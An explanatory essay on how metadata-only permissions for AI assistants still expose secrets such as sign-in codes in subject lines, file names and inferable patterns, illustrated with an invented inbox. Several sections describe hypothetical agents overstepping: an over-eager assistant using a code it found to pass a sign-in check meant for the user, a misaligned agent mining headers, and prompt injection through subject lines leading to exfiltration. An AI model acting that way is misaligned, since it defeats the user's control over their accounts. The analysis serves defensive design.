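# Why metadata-restricted access for AI assistants still exposes secrets

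## What metadata-only access means and what it is meant to prevent

Metadata-only access lets an AI assistant see data about a person's messages, files and appointments but not open them. For an email, the metadata include the sender, recipients, time, size, subject line and the labels that sort it into folders. For a file, they include the name and the date of the last change. This restriction limits the possible harm somewhat, but less than people who connect an assistant to their accounts are often told, because some metadata fields contain exactly what the user wants to keep private.

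Most such assistants are agents, meaning AI models that act through tools such as mail, a browser or a file system. Metadata-only access changes only what an agent can see, because what it can do is set separately.

### How a mailbox reaches the model

Connecting an assistant to a service takes a few clicks. According to Anthropic's instructions for Claude, the user picks a service from a directory, signs in, reviews the requested access and approves it. The user can later set each tool to run freely, only with approval, or not at all.

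The user grants an application one or more scopes, which are named permissions that each set the kind of data and the level of access. Google's mail service, Gmail, has one scope that covers a message's labels and headers but not its body, and others that cover reading all mail or sending it. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs.

Once the user has granted a scope, the agent can call the mail service, usually through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. Google's *MCP Reference* describes this server as a proxy that translates the service's responses into a form the AI application can use. In an example from Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, the user asks what a colleague said in her last email about a marketing plan. The application searches for threads from the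 colleague, retrieves the latest one and summarises it.

Whatever the service returns goes into the model's context, the text the model works from when it produces its next output. The access rules attached to each field in the mail database don't carry over to the context, where the returned data is just more text next to the user's request. Any limit on what the model receives therefore has to take effect before the data enters the context.

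The usual setup does not limit an agent to metadata. Google's instructions for connecting an agent to Gmail tell users to add scopes that include reading, composing and modifying mail. A user who wants to share only metadata must depart from those instructions.

### Headers, bodies and the odd case of the Subject

An email consists of a header section and, usually, a body. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2024) sets out this structure. The header section is a list of named fields, such as From, To, Date and Subject, which are commonly called headers. Each field has a name, a colon and a value. An empty line separates the header section from the body, which holds the text of the message and any attachments.

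Only the From and Date header fields are compulsory, so the Subject is optional. Many of the other fields help programs deliver a message, identify it or place it in a conversation, and some, such as the Message-ID, need not mean anything to a person. The Subject belongs to a small group of fields that Resnick describes as "intended to have only human-readable content". It is a header because it sits above the empty line that separates the headers from the body, but a person or a company's mailing program wrote it for the recipient to read. An older version of the standard, quoted in Bernstein's *Miscellaneous*, described the field as a summary of the message or an indication of its nature. A permission that hides the body but shows the headers therefore still reveals the sender's own summary of the message.

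Encrypted email has the same problem, because encrypting mail programs have mostly protected the body and left the headers readable. Gillmor, Hoeneisen and Melnikov observe in *Header Protection for Cryptographically Protected Email*, a standard published in August 2025, that most users treat the Subject the same way as the body and are surprised to find it visible in an encrypted message. The standard requires mail programs that follow it to hide the Subject by default, and its recommended method replaces the text with "[...]". It is meant to protect against strangers who inspect mail in transit, whereas an agent reads the mailbox at the user's invitation, but users make the same mistake about what the Subject reveals in both cases.

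Snippets and summaries often appear beside the headers. A snippet is the short preview that mail services show in a list of messages, and Google's *REST Resource* defines it as "a short part of the message text". A summary is new text that a program, now often an AI model, writes about a message. Both come from the body, so neither is strictly metadata, even though a user may see them in the same list as the sender and the date. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, an agent's search of a Gmail inbox returns the subject and the snippet by default.

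Google uses "metadata" inconsistently, so a user can't tell from the label alone whether it includes the subject line. Google's metadata scope covers the headers, including the Subject. But the tool that fetches a conversation for an agent has a "metadata only" format that leaves out both the subject and the snippet, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*.

### Eight lines from one inbox

Joan Pickett is an invented user who works in the accounts department of a furniture maker. On a Tuesday she receives eight messages. An assistant with access to her headers, but not to the bodies, gets this:

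| Line | Time | From | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:02 | Northway Payroll | 418207 is your sign-in code |
| 2 | 08:30 | Marlow Street Oncology Clinic | Reminder: your appointment on Thursday at 14:20 |
| 3 | 09:14 | Pell & Drummond, Employment Solicitors | Re: our call |
| 4 | 10:41 | Castle Recruitment | Next steps |
| 5 | 11:05 | Fenland Bank | Your balance is below £200 |
| 6 | 12:20 | Human Resources | Invitation: meeting on Friday at 10:00 |
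| 7 | 13:37 | Owen Tait | Shared with you: Redundancies_draft3.xlsx |
| 8 | 16:00 | The Rye Letter | Five loaves for beginners |

Line 1 contains a one-time code, a short number that a service sends to a user to check that she controls an account. It expires after one use or a few minutes. The code and the low balance in line 5 are both stated secrets, meaning that a single field contains each one outright. The file name in line 7 reveals that somebody at the company is planning redundancies, without anyone opening the file.

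Other secrets don't appear in any field, and an observer has to infer them by combining several. An employment solicitor, a recruiter and a meeting with Human Resources, all within four hours, suggest that Joan expects to lose her job or is preparing to leave it. This inferred secret may be wrong, since the meeting could be a routine review and recruiters write to people who never asked them to. Line 2 falls between the two kinds, because the subject states an appointment and only the clinic's name suggests an illness.

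The two kinds need different protection. Filtering out six-digit numbers would remove only the code. Removing the whole Subject column would also remove the balance and the file name, but an observer would still see the clinic, the solicitors, the recruiter and Human Resources, and could still infer most of the same things about Joan.

Besides their default, Gillmor and colleagues define a stricter policy, named "shy", which also strips the display names of senders and recipients and the writer's time zone, because these details might reveal something about the writer or the writer's relationship to the recipients. They do not recommend it as a default because it requires more of the software. Even this policy keeps the email addresses, and an address at a clinic's own domain reveals about as much as the clinic's name.

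### The case for withholding the rest

Metadata-only access keeps a great deal from the agent. The agent can't see the solicitor's advice in the body of line 3, the spreadsheet behind line 7, which presumably contains names, or the body of the clinic's message, which may say what the appointment is for. It also can't see sign-in links (also known as magic links), which log a user in when opened and are normally in the body. Many password resets go through email, as *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the risks of giving agents a mailbox, points out, so anyone who can read a person's mail may be able to take over that person's other accounts. Without access to message bodies, the agent can't see reset links or any codes that the sender kept out of the subject line.

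The restriction also works without the model's cooperation, which is probably its best feature. A user can tell an agent not to read message bodies, but that works only if the agent obeys. If the mail service never sends the bodies, the agent can't disclose them, even if it misbehaves or somebody tricks it. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, argues for this general approach. He is struck by how well the strongest models get through firewalls, and wants a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Metadata-only access is a modest step in that direction because it removes some of the data but none of the tools.

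Another argument for metadata-only access concerns prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in data and treats it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this as a type of social engineering in which a third party misleads the model. It is possible because the user's request and the retrieved data arrive as text in the same context, and the model has to judge which parts to act on. A planted instruction need not look like a command. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks in practice increasingly resemble the persuasion that fraudsters use on people.

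A mailbox is badly exposed to hostile instructions because anyone who knows the address can put text into it. Google warns people who connect an agent to Gmail not to have it process emails from unverified sources, but that advice is hard to follow with an inbox. Defenders of metadata-only access can reasonably argue that withholding message bodies removes most of the room for such instructions. A body can run to thousands of words, come with attachments, and use formatting that hides text from a human reader, while a subject line is plain text and usually short.

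Metadata-only access removes most of the text a sender controls, but the sender decides how much is left, because they write the Subject and choose the display name. Resnick limits a single line to 998 characters but lets a header field continue over further lines, so the field can be any length. People keep subject lines short by preference, and an attacker can ignore that convention. A mail service or an agent's developer could cut these fields off at a fixed length, but that would be a separate safeguard from the metadata permission.

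Google classes its metadata scope as "restricted", the same class as the scopes for reading all of a user's mail, and requires a security assessment of applications that store or transmit data obtained through it on servers.

### Learning a secret and passing it on

An agent has learned a secret once the secret stands in its context or follows from what stands there. The secret leaves the agent when it reaches anybody other than the user, for instance in an email the agent sends, in a request to a website, or in a form the agent fills in. One can happen without the other. (Many agents run on the servers of the company that supplies the model, so the text has already travelled some way by the time the agent learns anything. That is a question of trust in the company, and it arises even if the agent behaves perfectly.)

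*Agentic Email* describes a setup in which an agent may learn every secret in a mailbox but cannot send them out itself. The agent can read the mail but not change it, has no internet connection, and writes its draft replies to a plain text file for a person to check. The essay borrows Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of untrusted content, sensitive information and external communication, and this design removes the external communication. According to the essay, the restrictions also mean that the agent can do much less than one with full access.

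Metadata-only access instead limits what the agent can learn, without limiting how it can send information out. If Joan's assistant reads only headers but also controls a browser, it can send out the code in line 1 within seconds. An assistant with no outside connection cannot send the code anywhere, even if it reads every word of her mail. The code is worthless after a few minutes, while the news that Joan may be about to lose her job could interest somebody for months.

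### Three kinds of agent

How well a restriction holds depends on why the agent misuses data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a permission system for the company's coding agent, lists four causes of dangerous actions: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. For limits on access, the first two can be grouped, since in both cases the agent oversteps while trying to do the user's task. That leaves three kinds of agent to judge any design against.

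In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hijacks an agent by placing instructions in text that it reads. The outsider also needs a way to receive whatever the agent finds, and is usually after something specific, such as Joan's code. Metadata-only access limits the text in which an outsider can place instructions and keeps many of the things worth stealing out of the agent's reach, but the agent can still read a code in a subject line.

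A misaligned agent pursues an aim its user would reject. Nobody has to plant any text, so the argument about shortening the text that an agent reads doesn't apply. The risk depends on which data the agent gets and which tools it has. The agent may also have a long time to work. An agent that had sorted Joan's mail for a year would have seen thousands of header lines, and could draw conclusions from them that no outsider would have known to ask for.

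An over-eager agent keeps to the user's task but uses data the user did not mean it to use. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that uses a credential it happened to find, and says this is tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. Suppose Joan asks her assistant to download last month's payslip. The payroll site requires a code, and the agent enters the one from line 1, which is already in its context. No one has attacked anything, and Joan may well be pleased to have the payslip. But the site sent the code to check that Joan herself was signing in, and the agent passed that check for her without asking her or opening any messages.

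## What each metadata permission returns

Joan's assistant could use the code in line 1 because her mail service had returned the subject line. The metadata permissions for Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook both return the subject and withhold the body. A file list includes every file's name, while a calendar shared at the free/busy level shows little except times.

### Mail, files and calendars, field by field

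An application with Gmail's metadata scope, gmail.metadata, can fetch a message in two formats. One returns only the message's ID and labels. The other, according to Google, returns "only email message ID, labels, and email headers", which include the subject, sender and recipients. Gmail rejects requests for its two remaining formats because they contain the body.

Google's *Gmail API . users . messages* lists other fields a message can have, including the snippet, an estimated size and the file name of each attachment. Read literally, the word "only" rules out all of these, though a developer who relies on that should check a real response. Google also lets an application choose which headers to request, so it could leave out the Subject. The application makes that choice with each request, and the user has no say in it.

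Applications reach Outlook mail through Microsoft Graph, the company's common interface to its customers' data. According to Microsoft, the Graph permission Mail.ReadBasic covers everything about a message except the body, the preview, attachments and "extended properties". Because Microsoft lists what the permission excludes, whereas Google lists what its format includes, Mail.ReadBasic will presumably cover any new message property unless Microsoft adds it to the exceptions.

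Besides the subject, sender and recipients, Microsoft's list of message properties includes the follow-up flag, whether the user has read the message, and whether Outlook classifies it as "focused" or "other". An application can see that a message has an attachment but not the attachment's name. Mail.ReadBasic withholds the preview, which is the first 255 characters of the body. Each message also has a web link that opens the whole message in any browser signed in to the mailbox, so the permission hides the body from the application but not from an agent that also controls such a browser.

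Microsoft included the subject deliberately. *New basic read access to a users mailbox* (2019), Microsoft's announcement of the permission, gives the example of an application that copies the time, sender, subject and web link of each incoming message into a customer record. A salesperson who opens that record later needs the subject to know what the message was about.

Google Drive has two metadata scopes, one of them read-only. An application with the read-only scope can list the files a user owns or has been given access to by others, according to Google's *Method* page for listing Drive files. File names raise the same problem as subject lines. A storage service treats them as metadata, but people usually write them to tell others what the files contain.

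Free/busy is a calendar-sharing level that people mostly use with colleagues who need to find a meeting time. It shows when each busy period starts and ends, but not titles, guests or descriptions.

| Field | Gmail: gmail.metadata | Outlook: Mail.ReadBasic | Drive: metadata scopes | Calendar: free/busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject or title | Yes | Yes | Yes, the file name | No |
| Snippet or preview | No, by Google's description | No | No | No |
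| Sender | Yes | Yes | The file's owner | No |
| Recipients | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, as a list of people with access | No |
| Labels | Yes | Yes, as categories | On request | No |
| Attachment names | No, by Google's description | No, only whether there is an attachment | Does not apply | No |
| Size | No, by Google's description | No | Yes | Only the length of each busy period |
| Date and time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

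Both mail permissions return all eight lines from Joan's inbox in full, including the code, the low bank balance and the name of the redundancy file. Mail.ReadBasic also returns a few more details, such as whether she has opened the solicitors' reply.

If the redundancy file is in Drive, the Drive scope returns its name even if Joan has deleted the email about it. It also returns the names of the other files she can open. For somebody in an accounts department, those names may reveal more than the inbox does.

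Free/busy sharing hides much more. If Joan has put both appointments in her calendar, an observer learns that she is busy on Thursday at 14:20 and on Friday at 10:00, but not that the appointments are with a clinic and Human Resources. It is also the only one of the four views that contains no text written by other people, so an outsider cannot plant an instruction in it. In the other three, an outsider can choose the subject of an email or the name of a shared file. Free/busy sharing still reveals patterns, such as an absence at the same hour every week.

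### Why Gmail refuses searches

An application that holds only the gmail.metadata scope can't search the mailbox. According to Google's *Method* page for listing Gmail messages, the search parameter "cannot be used" under this scope. Google gives no reason there.

Gmail's search covers message bodies as well as headers. If an application could search Joan's mail but not read it, it could still search for "redundancy" and get a list of matching messages. If line 3 were among them and its headers did not contain the word, the result would reveal that the solicitors had used it in the body of their reply.

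Each search for a word reveals whether each message contains it. A single yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit, so a search of Joan's eight messages, with 2⁸ = 256 possible results, can reveal up to eight bits. Most searches would reveal far less, since most words appear in none of the messages or in nearly all of them. But an application can run many searches, and each may reveal a little more of the hidden text.

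Google's *Searching for Messages* explains that the same parameter handles searches by sender and date, so the refusal also blocks harmless searches. The application can still filter by label and list up to 500 messages at a time, including spam and deleted mail if it requests them. The list contains only ID numbers, so the application has to fetch each message's headers separately.

Reading through headers can show the model more private data than a search would. Suppose Joan asks for the latest message from her clinic. An assistant with full access can search for the clinic's address and fetch one message. An assistant with only gmail.metadata has to work back through the headers from the newest message, and it reads the name of the redundancy file and the bank balance before it reaches the clinic's message. Its developer can avoid this by having ordinary software check the headers and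 pass only the matching message to the model, but the metadata scope does not require that.

Google Drive's fullText search term matches text inside files as well as their names and descriptions. If Drive accepts that term from an application with only a metadata scope, the application can test for words in files it is not allowed to open. This is worth checking before relying on the scope to hide file contents. Microsoft does not mention search in its description of Mail.ReadBasic, so it is also worth checking whether an application with that permission can search message bodies.

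### What the "restricted" class means

Google divides Gmail scopes into three classes according to how much review an application needs. Non-sensitive scopes need only basic verification, sensitive scopes need additional verification, and restricted scopes have a separate verification process. Applications that use restricted scopes and store or transmit the data on servers also need a security assessment. During review, Google also asks developers to justify the scopes they want, according to its *Requesting Minimum Scopes*.

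Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists both of Drive's metadata scopes as restricted, along with gmail.metadata and the scopes for reading all mail. This is fair evidence that Google considers the headers of a whole mailbox sensitive, but it doesn't show that Google considers them as dangerous as message bodies.

The classes seem to depend largely on how much of an account an application can reach. Google defines restricted scopes as those that provide "wide access" to user data. None of its scopes for add-ons, small applications that run inside Gmail, is restricted. An add-on needs only a sensitive scope to view messages while it is running, whether it can view their bodies or only their metadata. Google therefore puts metadata and content in the same class for add-ons, as it does for applications with wide access.

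The classes also do not rank scopes by the harm an agent could do. Google classes the scope for sending email on a user's behalf as sensitive rather than restricted, although an agent could use it to pass on any secret it had learned. The restricted list contains no calendar scopes, so an application that can read the title of every appointment faces a lighter review than one that can read email headers, even though Joan's calendar could reveal more than her headers.

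The classification also gives developers little reason to choose the narrower scope. An application that requests gmail.metadata faces the same class of review as one that requests permission to read everything, and it can't search. Google's policy of requesting the minimum access favors the narrower scope, but a developer can usually think of a feature that needs the message body.

Microsoft's consent rules also do little to favour the narrower permission. Microsoft says users can grant Mail.ReadBasic for their own mailbox without an administrator's consent, but they can also do this for Mail.ReadWrite, which lets an application read, change and delete mail.

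### What assistants request

Users generally can't choose a metadata-only level when they connect an assistant to their mail. The application's developer chooses which scopes to request, and the user accepts or declines them. Google and Microsoft both offer a metadata-only permission, but Joan can use it only if the assistant's developer has built a connection that requests it.

Google's instructions for connecting an agent to Gmail include permissions for much more than metadata. On a page covering several of its services, Google gives a shorter list of Gmail scopes that still includes permission to read all mail. For Drive, that page lists a scope for reading files rather than a metadata scope. Google's sample settings for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, also request permission to read and compose mail.

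OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users consent to the specific scopes an app requests, which are listed in full on the consent screen of the service they are connecting. In a company's workspace, administrators can allow or block individual actions and require a user's confirmation before ChatGPT reads or writes anything. They can also let ChatGPT enable new read actions automatically as OpenAI adds them, so the assistant's access may grow without anyone deciding to expand it.

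OpenAI also describes "metadata-first discovery", which reduces the load on the connected service. ChatGPT first makes small requests that return only metadata, picks out the relevant items, and then fetches their content. This probably also reduces the amount of text that enters the context, but it doesn't restrict access, because ChatGPT can still fetch the rest.

Claude has a setting for each tool, so a user could block the one that opens messages and keep the one that searches them. A ChatGPT administrator could do much the same with individual actions. With a server like Google's, this is the closest most users can get to metadata-only access, but it protects less than gmail.metadata does. Google's search tool returns snippets by default, and the agent can still run searches, which may reveal words in messages it can't open.

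Microsoft runs both Copilot and the mailbox, so users of the workplace version don't choose mail scopes on a consent screen as they would for an outside application. Copilot works with mail and files the user can already open, so Microsoft or the employer's administrator would have to provide a metadata-only level.

Other kinds of software show that a narrower connection is practical. Affinity, which makes software for managing business contacts, offers an Outlook connection that requests only Mail.ReadBasic for mail, though it also requests permission to read the user's calendars. Email Meter, which measures things like response times, requests full reading permission even though the company says its systems never read message bodies. It needs extended properties to tell which email answers which, and Mail.ReadBasic leaves those out. Customers therefore have to trust the company not to read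 the bodies, which a permission that included extended properties but not bodies could have prevented.

### Limits on single fields in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol has no permission for a single field such as the Subject. A server offers tools, an application calls one, and the server returns a result containing the fields its developer chose. The developer can leave out the Subject, but the protocol doesn't require that omission or give the user a standard way to request it.

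Google's Gmail server offers a metadata-only view of messages but doesn't enforce it. Its tool for fetching a conversation has an optional input that sets the format. By default, according to Google, the tool returns the plain text of each message. The metadata-only format returns fields such as the sender, recipients, labels and a link for viewing the message. When an agent calls the tool, the model in effect chooses the format. An agent can use the metadata-only format to avoid reading more than it needs, but if it is hijacked, it can still request the body, because the connection already has permission to read it.

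A company can enforce the narrower format by placing a check between the model and the server. ChatGPT has such a feature, Parameter Constraints, which lets administrators set rules for the inputs that the model sends to a tool. OpenAI gives the example of limiting an email search to messages from approved senders. An administrator whose company had connected Google's server could presumably use this feature to block formats other than metadata-only. The rule would also have to reject calls that don't specify a format, since those return the text of the message. The search tool would need a similar rule, because its default view includes the subject and the snippet. With both rules in place, Joan's assistant could see that Northway Payroll had written to her at 08:02 but would not receive the code.

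## Sign-in codes in subject lines

Several well-known companies have put sign-in codes in the subject line, as Northway Payroll did with Joan's, so that users can read them in a notification without opening the message. This does little harm while only Joan reads her mail, but an assistant with access to her headers can read the codes too.

### From request to expiry

To sign in to the payroll site, Joan enters her username and password. The site generates a random numeric code, stores it and emails it to her registered address. She types the code into the page, and the site checks it against the stored copy, lets her in and cancels the code.

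Many services email a code only when a sign-in looks unusual. *More Than Just Good Passwords?* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2020) describes how such a service records features like the device and location and uses them to estimate risk. The service lets the user in if the risk is low and may block the attempt if it is high. At medium risk, for instance when someone signs in from a new device in a familiar place, it typically asks for further proof, such as an emailed code.

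A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so it needs other protection against guessing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out the usual rules for codes that a service sends to a separate device. The code must be random, have at least six digits, work only once and expire within 10 minutes. The service must also limit the number of wrong attempts, and sending a new code must not reset that count. These rules work well against guessing but don't stop somebody who can read the code, because that person needs only one attempt.

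### Why a mailbox opens other accounts

Wang, Arora and Reiter point out in *The 2FA Illusion* that a service that uses emailed codes or links depends on the user's email provider for much of its security. If the user's mailbox has a weak password, every account that relies on it for sign-in is about as weak.

Most websites also let users reset a forgotten password by email. In *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, Li, Chen and colleagues examined 239 of the most visited sites and found that access to the registered email address was enough to reset the password on 89.1% of them. They estimated that an intruder with access only to the mailbox could take over accounts on 81.1% of the sites. Most of the other sites prevented this by requiring a username or blocking unusual sign-ins.

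Those figures date from before 2020, and more sites now offer a second check at sign-in. That check may not help much if people can also remove it through email. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Amft and colleagues simulated lockouts on 71 live accounts at sites that offer such checks, and got back into 52.1% of the accounts using only the registered email address.

A header-only reader can do less than an intruder with the whole mailbox, because reset messages often contain a link, which is normally in the body. But Li and colleagues also found sites that send a one-time code to enter in a reset form. If the sender puts that code in the subject, a header-only reader may be able to do as much as someone with the whole mailbox. How much the restriction protects Joan's other accounts therefore depends on how other companies write their emails, which neither she nor her assistant's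 developer controls.

Li and colleagues propose that email providers require an extra check, such as a code sent by text message, before anyone can open a password reset email. This would protect a reset link even from an intruder who has Joan's email password. It would give much less protection to a code in the subject line, because the intruder could read the code without opening the message.

### What senders gain from it

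Services put sign-in codes in subject lines mainly for speed. A phone shows the subject of a new email in a notification, so the user can read the code and go straight back to the sign-in page.

Wiefling, Patil and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods*, tested whether putting the code in the subject line saves time. They had noticed that some services do this when a user registers, but not when they check a suspicious sign-in. Between July and October 2019 they recruited 592 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Of these, 499 completed the study, and they analysed 451 after removing people who failed an attention check or whose answers about their devices didn't fit.

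Each participant registered on a test website, signed in with a password and then had to confirm the sign-in by email. One group received a six-digit code in the email body, another received it in both the subject and the body, and a third received a link to a page for confirming the device. Some participants used only a computer, some used only a phone, and others used the website on a computer and checked their email on a phone.

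| | Code in body | Code in subject and body | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 147 | 148 | 156 |
| Succeeded at the first attempt | 95.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Reported feeling anxious | 7.5% | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| Reported feeling nervous | 15.6% | 6.1% | 10.9% |
| Reported feeling neutral | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Across all groups, the median participant took 33.82 seconds to confirm the sign-in. Entering the code or following the link took a median of three to six seconds, depending on the group and device. Participants spent most of the remaining time waiting for the email and opening it, which a code in the subject line should shorten.

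But the researchers found no significant difference in total time between a code in the subject and a code in the body, whichever devices people used. Codes in the subject were significantly faster only than links, and only when participants did everything on a computer. The study could have missed a real saving of a few seconds, since each combination of method and device had between 30 and 72 participants and their times varied widely. Still, these measurements give a company little basis for deciding where to put its code.

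For the last step alone, on a computer, the link was slower than both kinds of code, probably because of the extra confirmation page. Most people using a computer copied and pasted the code. When participants had to read a code on a phone and type it into a computer, the link was faster than a code in the message body.

The researchers also asked participants to name three feelings they had when the site asked them to verify their identity. People who received a link were about twice as likely to say they felt anxious, perhaps because security training tells people not to click links in emails. People who saw the code in the subject line were the least likely to feel nervous, which the researchers attribute to not having to open an unfamiliar message. But that group's most common feelings were more negative overall, and "annoying" was among the most frequent answers in every group.

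Wiefling and colleagues conclude that a code in the subject line could save time while feeling much like the usual method. They recommend that website owners choose a design that suits their application and avoid asking for email confirmation too often. Their tentative conclusion about saving time is reasonable, since the participants were American crowdworkers who each confirmed only one sign-in. People who confirm sign-ins every week may come to value a code they can read at a glance.

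### A second reader

Wiefling and colleagues also compared how well the three methods resist attackers. The weakest attacker in their comparison guesses passwords. A stronger one already has the user's password from a leak at another site where the user had the same password. The strongest runs a fake copy of the website and tricks the user into signing in there.

According to the analysis, all three methods stop the first two attackers. The fake website can defeat either kind of code, because the user types the code into the wrong page and the attacker passes it on, but it can't defeat the link, which takes the user to the real site. The subject line makes no difference to any of these results.

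The case for putting sign-in codes in subject lines depends on three assumptions: the user's mailbox has a different password from the account, the mailbox password hasn't leaked, and the attacker can't see the user's screen. Under these assumptions, an attacker can read either the whole message or none of it, so moving the code from the body to the subject exposes it to nobody new.

An assistant with metadata-only access can still read subject lines. Suppose somebody has obtained Joan's payroll password from a leak elsewhere and has also hijacked her assistant, which can send text to outsiders. If Northway Payroll puts the sign-in code in the subject line, the intruder can get the code from the assistant and sign in, which wouldn't be possible if the code were in the body. The researchers' conclusion that the two placements are equally secure was reasonable in 2020, when few people gave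 software a partial view of their mail and left it running, but it doesn't apply to a mailbox with an assistant attached.

Researchers already knew it was risky to assume that only the recipient would read an email. *Web password recovery* (2018) warns that forwarding a reset email to a third party, accidentally or deliberately, may compromise its contents. Connecting an assistant carries a similar risk for every header in the mailbox, including those of future messages.

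### Which services do it, and what email companies advise

Wiefling and colleagues modelled their subject line on registration emails from LinkedIn, Facebook and Slack. In *12 things you can do today to make your transactional emails work*, Tavares names Canva, Slack, LinkedIn, Gravatar and Instagram. The team at his company, Broodnet, which sells email addresses for AI agents, had scored more than 160 automated emails from their own inboxes. Some of the emails were up to ten years old, so these companies may have changed their practice since.

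Nobody seems to have measured how often sign-in codes appear in subject lines. Broodnet's five senders come from one team's inboxes, and the 160 emails also include welcome messages and notifications, so dividing five by 160 would not give a meaningful rate. The examples do show that large services have put codes in subject lines.

Email delivery companies disagree about whether to put sign-in codes in subject lines. Tavares recommends it partly because an agent can then extract the code "without opening the message". This makes sense for his customers, whose agents have their own addresses and receive codes for accounts they opened themselves. But a sender can't tell whether an address belongs to an agent or to a person like Joan, whose assistant was only supposed to see her headers.

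In *Two-Factor Authentication Email Template for Login Codes*, Polotnianko, a co-founder of the email company Sequenzy, advises senders, "Do not put the code in the subject line." The advice is meant to protect codes from accidental sharing. Polotnianko's suggested subject line includes only the product's name and a notice that the message contains a verification code.

Postmark's *How transactional email subject lines can help users save time* takes a position between the two. It counts password resets and authentication messages among the emails that users should open, but for receipts, refunds and deliveries it recommends putting the essential facts in the subject line. Its templates include the name of a product and the price paid. Senders who followed this advice would keep Joan's codes out of her headers but include details of much of her shopping.

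Leaving the code out of the subject line doesn't protect it from an assistant that also receives snippets. In sample code from Nylas, which provides tools for sending email, the subject is "Your verification code" and the body is a single line with the code and its expiry time. A body that short would fit easily into a preview like Outlook's, and probably into the snippets that Google's Gmail server returns with search results. To keep the code out of both the subject and the snippet, the sender would have to put enough other text before it in the body, which makes the code less convenient for the user to find.

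### NIST's rule against email

Under NIST's guidelines, email "SHALL NOT be used for out-of-band authentication", meaning a sign-in check that uses a separate channel to a device in the user's possession. A code sent to a phone by text message can qualify, subject to further conditions.

NIST gives three reasons against sending sign-in codes by email. Someone may be able to open the mailbox with only a password, intercept the message in transit or at a mail server, or redirect the mail, for instance by tampering with the system that matches internet names to addresses. NIST doesn't list the case of an assistant that the user has connected to the mailbox, but the first reason is similar. A code sent by email doesn't prove that the user has a particular device, because anyone with access to the mailbox can read it from anywhere.

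The rule exempts two kinds of code that matter for Joan: codes that confirm an email address, and recovery codes, which help a user who has lost their normal way of signing in. An emailed recovery code may stay valid for up to 24 hours, compared with 10 minutes for one sent by text message. NIST partly makes up for this on accounts with stronger protection, where an emailed code alone isn't enough for recovery. The user must present a second code obtained by another method, use another sign-in method already linked to the account, or prove their identity again.

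NIST wrote these guidelines for US government services, so a payroll company or an online shop can keep emailing codes without breaking a rule. Companies that do so have chosen a method that is cheap, familiar and usable by anybody with an email address.

The guidelines also explain why services ask users to copy a code rather than approve a request. Attackers had sent people so many approval requests that some accepted one just to make them stop. NIST now requires the user to transfer a code between the two channels, as evidence that the user is actively taking part. Both channels may end on the same device, as long as the device doesn't pass information between them without the user's participation.

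An assistant that reads mail and controls a browser can do that, as Joan's over-eager assistant did to download her payslip. Her request for the payslip might loosely count as participation, but the site can't distinguish this from a hijacked assistant signing in while she is asleep.

### How Android hides codes from other apps

Phone makers have faced a similar problem with notifications. An app that mirrors notifications to a watch, for example, may have permission to read all of them, including those with codes. GitHub's *Exposure of sensitive information to notifications* advises developers not to put passwords or codes in notifications, since other apps may read them.

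According to Google's *I/O 2024* (2024), the Android 15 operating system stops most apps from reading one-time codes in notifications, with exceptions such as companion apps for wearables. It also hides notification content from remote viewers while the user shares their screen.

Android Authority's *Android 16 automatically hides some sensitive notifications from the lock screen* (2024) describes a system service that checks the text of each notification for a code and removes sensitive content before passing the notification to other apps, even those the user has allowed to read all notifications. Android 16 extends the protection to the lock screen, but only in riskier situations, such as when the phone has no Wi-Fi connection and nobody has unlocked it recently.

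The exceptions are narrow enough to exclude some legitimate software. Redman's *DRAFT*, a proposed change to an app from the free-software project KDE, explains that Android gives access to sensitive notifications only to apps that are signed by the manufacturer or hold a particular system role. The KDE app would suit the role for companion computers, but Android requires apps in that role to be installed as part of the system.

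Google later strengthened the protection for text messages. In Android 17, many apps with permission to read texts must wait three hours to read codes sent in special formats that identify the intended app or website, according to Google's *Behavior changes*. For apps built for Android 17, the delay also applies to ordinary texts with codes, according to Google's *Cambios en el comportamiento*. The intended app can still read a specially formatted code immediately, as can the phone's default messaging app.

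None of this protects Joan's inbox from her assistant, which gets her headers from the mail service over the internet and doesn't read the notifications on her phone. Google may therefore hide a code from an app on her phone while Gmail returns the same code, in a subject line, to an application with the metadata scope.

Android protects the code based on what the text contains, whereas the mail permissions depend on which field the text is in. Checking the text suits codes better, since a code is equally sensitive in a subject, a snippet or a notification. But the software has to recognise a code before it can hide it, and it will sometimes miss one or hide an order number by mistake. A delay like Android's would also need to be longer for email, because three hours outlasts nearly any sign-in code but not a recovery code that stays valid for 24 hours.

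### Codes, links and passkeys compared

A sign-in link works much like a code. The service emails the user a web address containing a long random string, and the user's browser returns the string when the user opens the link. Because the string is too long to type comfortably, senders put the link in the body. A header-only reader therefore doesn't get it, though it still sees which service sent a link and when.

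Passkeys work without email. When Joan creates one, her device generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the website. At each sign-in, the site sends a random challenge and her device signs it with the private key, usually after checking her fingerprint, face or PIN. The site verifies the signature with the public key. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) explains that the signature is also tied to the site's domain, so a fake website can't use it.

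| Sign-in method | What the headers reveal | What the body adds |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the subject | The code, the service and the time | Nothing more needed to sign in |
| Code in the body | The service, the time and usually that the message contains a code | The code |
| Sign-in link | The service, the time and usually that the message contains a link | The link |
| Passkey | Nothing, unless the service emails an alert about the sign-in | No code or link |

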